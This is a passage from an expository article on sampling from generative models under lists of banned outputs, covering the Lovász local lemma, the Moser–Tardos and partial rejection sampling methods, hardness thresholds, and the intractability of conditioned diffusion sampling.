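The Lovász local lemma, which Paul Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975, gives a condition under which one must exist. Sason (2026), in *The Lovász Local Lemma*, states the usual version. Suppose each ban has a probability of at most p of being broken, and each is independent of all the others except at most D. If

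e × p × (D + 1) ≤ 1,

where e is about 2.718, then some output breaks none of the bans.

This condition doesn't depend on the total number of bans. If p is one in 1,000, each ban can overlap with up to 366 others, even in a list of a million bans. Adding up the probabilities would guarantee a permitted output only for lists of fewer than 1,000 bans.

However, the lemma guarantees very little surviving probability mass. For n bans, Sason's lower bound is (D/(D + 1))^n, which is about 10^−1185 in this example. Even if the million bans were independent, only about one output in 10^434 would survive. Haeupler, Saha and Srinivasan note in *New Constructive Aspects of the Lovász Local Lemma* (2011) that rejection sampling typically takes exponential time under the lemma's conditions.

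### Finding a permitted output

Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, gave a fast way to find a permitted output. It applies when the output consists of independent random variables, such as the pictures in the album, and each ban depends on only some of them. The procedure is:

1. Draw every variable at random.
2. If any ban is broken, pick one that is and redraw only its variables.
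3. Repeat until no ban is broken.

For a million bans with a D of 366, this takes at most about 2,700 redraws on average.

But the procedure can make some permitted outputs too common. In the earlier example of three random binary digits with "11" banned, each of the five permitted strings should have a probability of 20%. If the procedure always repairs the leftmost violation first, it produces 000, 001 and 010 with a probability of 22.2% each, and 100 and 101 with 16.7% each. The bias comes from the string 011. Repairing it redraws the last two digits and keeps the initial 0, so 011 can become 000, 001 or 010, but not 100 or 101.

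Haeupler and colleagues proved a limit on such a bias. If an event shares variables with at most D bans, the procedure can make it at most e times as likely as in the base distribution. The same limit applies to the exact target, but the two distributions can still differ, since an event could be near the limit in one and rare in the other. Harris and Srinivasan (2015), in *Algorithmic and enumerative aspects of the Moser-Tardos distribution*, proved that the procedure's output keeps much of the base distribution's randomness, as measured by entropy. That may be enough for an operator who only wants varied, permitted outputs.

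### Redrawing enough to remove the bias

*Uniform Sampling Through the Lovász Local Lemma* (Guo, Jerrum and Liu, 2016) proved that the Moser–Tardos procedure is exact if any two overlapping bans are mutually exclusive. This holds, for example, if the three-digit string bans "10" instead of "11". A violation in the first two digits requires a 0 in the middle, and a violation in the last two requires a 1 there, so they can't both happen. The procedure then produces each of the four permitted strings, 000, 001, 011 and 111, exactly a quarter of the time.

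For other bans, they introduced partial rejection sampling, which redraws a larger part of the output. It starts with the set of broken bans and checks each neighbouring ban, meaning one that shares a variable with a ban in the set. If the current values of the shared variables could form part of a violation of the neighbour, the method adds the neighbour to the set. It repeats this until no more bans qualify, then redraws every variable that the bans in the set involve.

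When "11" is banned, this means redrawing each run of two or more 1s and the 0 on each side. In the string 0100110010, the method redraws the fourth to seventh digits and keeps the other six. It redraws the adjacent 0s because a 1 in either place would have lengthened the run and changed which digits it redrew, so keeping them would make 0s too common there. The other six digits could have had any other permitted values without changing which digits the method redrew, so keeping them introduces no such bias.

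In the three-digit example, the method redraws all three digits after any violation, which is ordinary rejection sampling. In longer strings, it can usually keep most of the output. *Fundamentals of Partial Rejection Sampling* (Jerrum, 2021) describes the method as closely related to the Moser–Tardos procedure, with the added requirement that the output follow a specified distribution.

Guo and colleagues proved that the method is always exact when it stops, but it may take very long to stop. Two conditions together guarantee that the expected number of redraws grows only in proportion to the number of bans. The first is that p × D² stays below about 0.06. The second is that the values of shared variables seldom leave a neighbouring ban at risk of being violated, which limits how far the redrawn region spreads.

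### Why sampling is harder than finding

Guo and colleagues point out that even approximate sampling is NP-hard in general once p × D² exceeds a certain constant, so the dependence on D² is not only a weakness of this method. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for all such problems. Finding a single permitted output remains easy until p × D reaches about 1/e.

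One proof that sampling is hard for a family of bans uses a network of points connected by links. Each point has ten on/off switches and counts as "occupied" if all ten are off. Each link bans both of its ends from being occupied, which rules out one setting of their 20 switches. Finding a permitted setting is trivial, because turning every switch on breaks no ban. But drawing permitted settings with equal probability would also produce random sets of occupied points with no links between them, each with a specific probability. Earlier work had already proved that sampling those sets is NP-hard when each point has enough links.

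The square comes from how one ban affects others indirectly. *A Counting and Sampling Lovász Local Lemma* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence through groups of bans that share no variables but are linked two steps apart by a common neighbour. Each ban has up to about D² others at that distance, so the number of groups of size t grows roughly as (eD²)^(t−1). The chance of breaking every ban in a group is at most p^t. If e × p × D² is well below 1, larger groups matter less, and a sampler can correct the distribution locally. Otherwise, distant parts of the output may affect one another too strongly for local correction.

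### Thresholds for bans on 20 switches

Suppose each ban rules out one combination of settings for 20 random switches. Each banned combination has a probability of one in 1,048,576. For each limit, the table shows how many bans can involve the same switch.

| Bans per switch | Condition on overlaps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | None | Exact sampling in near-linear time (Liu, Wang and colleagues) |
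| Up to 62 | Overlapping bans share at least 10 switches | Exact sampling in linear time (Guo and colleagues) |
| Up to 155 | Overlapping bans share at least 10 switches | Exact sampling in near-linear time (Liu, Wang and colleagues) |
| 2,784 or more | None, or exactly 10 shared switches | NP-hard in general (Liu, Wang and colleagues) |
| Up to about 19,300 | None | A permitted setting exists and is easy to find |
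| Up to about 19,300 | Overlapping bans are mutually exclusive | Exact sampling is easy (Guo and colleagues) |

Guo and colleagues' hardness threshold was 4,096 bans per switch. Their overlap condition limits how far the redrawn region spreads. If two overlapping bans share ten switches, the chance that all ten have the dangerous setting is one in 1,024, so redrawing one ban rarely adds its neighbours to the region. If they share only one switch, the chance is one in two, and the region could spread across most of the output.

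The best result now comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who proved in 2026 that exact sampling is feasible whenever

4e × p × (D + 1)² ≤ 1.

For 20-switch bans, this condition allows each ban to overlap with up to 309 others, however many switches they share. The average number of times the sampler checks a ban is proportional to the length of the list. In 2022, the best general method still required p × D⁵ to be below a constant. Ignoring constants, that limit allows about 16 overlaps, while a limit on p × D² allows about 1,000. The known hard cases begin where p × D² is close to 30, so the new condition has the right form, but a wide gap in the constants remains.

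Two other papers from September 2026 give similar results for approximate samplers. *A sampling Lovász Local Lemma* (Achlioptas, 2026) covers the same range, but the running time is a power of the problem's size, and the guaranteed exponent could be in the thousands for 20-switch bans with 300 overlaps. *A general counting and sampling Lovász local lemma* (Jain, Mizgerd and Pham, 2026) proves a running-time bound whose exponent does not depend on the number of overlaps. Its theorem also allows some bans to be much more likely to be broken than others and the variables to have unequal probabilities, which are both more realistic for a ban list.

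All three methods add the bans one at a time and correct the distribution after each. In the three-digit example, banning "11" in the first two digits leaves six equally likely strings. Banning it in the last two then removes 011, whose probability of 1/6 has to be divided equally among the other five strings. A local repair would give it all to 000, 001 and 010. Achlioptas's procedure therefore sometimes continues past the first permitted string, through forbidden strings, to other permitted ones, with probabilities chosen so that every permitted string ends up equally likely.

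### When conditioning a diffusion model is intractable

Sampling from a diffusion model can be fast but become intractable once conditions are imposed on the output. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, assuming that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

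The construction uses a distribution of pairs (s, f(s)), where s is a random string and f is a one-way function. Sampling a pair is easy, because one can draw s and then compute f(s). But sampling a pair with a given f(s) is infeasible, because it requires finding a string that f maps to that value.

For a fair test of diffusion models, a neural network of moderate size also had to be able to estimate the scores at every noise level. Gupta and colleagues therefore encoded each binary digit of f(s) as a number on one of two fine, interleaved grids. Heavy noise blurs the grids together, so the network can ignore them. Under light noise, the network can round each number to the nearest grid point and use that to compute the score. As a result, the ordinary diffusion sampler is fast and accurate, but any algorithm that samples accurately under the condition takes more than polynomial time in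 some cases.

If some one-way functions take exponential time to reverse, then no method can be much faster than rejection sampling in the worst case. Sequential Monte Carlo would also need exponentially many particles.

The theorem concerns noisy measurements of an image, so applying it to prohibitions is an inference, but a small one, because requiring a number to be on one of two grids amounts to banning the other. Each such ban removes about half of the outputs, and 100 of them would leave about one in 10^30.

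A diffusion sampler can fail even when another method can easily sample from the target distribution. In *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, Montanari and Vu (2026) studied large tables of numbers made by multiplying a random list, mostly zeros, by itself. A few lines of code can produce such a table, but under a widely accepted conjecture, no fast program can remove noise from it as well as is theoretically possible. They proved that, if the conjecture holds, a denoiser can score almost as well in training as any fast program yet generate samples very far from the correct distribution. Running diffusion on the list and then multiplying avoids the problem, but only if someone knows that the table has this structure. Prohibitions could in principle create a target with the same problem, although Montanari and Vu did not study them.

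### What the worst cases mean for trained models

These hardness results describe how the required computation grows with problem size in the worst case, and a problem of moderate size may be easy. For example, the network with 3,000 points and 2,784 links per point has 30,000 switches and about 4.2 million bans, and it belongs to the family for which sampling is NP-hard. But a random setting of the switches leaves at most one point occupied 21% of the time, and such a setting can't break any ban. Rejection sampling would therefore need fewer than five draws on average. Sampling becomes hard only as the network grows and the probability that a random setting breaks no ban shrinks towards zero.

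The arrangement of the bans can also matter more than their number. When the text comes from a hidden Markov model, an automaton can handle thousands of banned phrases exactly, because each phrase covers only adjacent tokens. The networks that make sampling hard lack this simple order. Nobody has shown that ordinary lists of banned words or image concepts resemble those networks, or that a model trained on photographs contains anything like a one-way function.

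The encouraging theorems don't carry over to trained models either, because they assume independent variables, and neighbouring pixels and words depend heavily on one another. The random numbers that drive the sampler are independent, but almost every one of them can affect whether the finished picture is violent, so if we used them as the variables, every ban would overlap with every other. The local lemma would then apply only if the bans' probabilities added up to less than about 0.37. In that case, at least 63% of outputs would violate no ban, and rejection sampling would need fewer than 1.6 draws on average anyway.

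Partial rejection would be more useful for outputs with separate parts, such as the album, or a large batch of product descriptions in which a few bans compare neighbouring items. For a single picture or story, the surviving mass remains the most useful guide. An operator can estimate it by generating 1,000 outputs from the base model and counting how many pass every ban. If 50 pass, rejection sampling will take about 20 draws per accepted output, regardless of the worst-case theorems. If none pass, the surviving mass is probably below 0.3%, which would mean more than 300 draws per accepted output on average.
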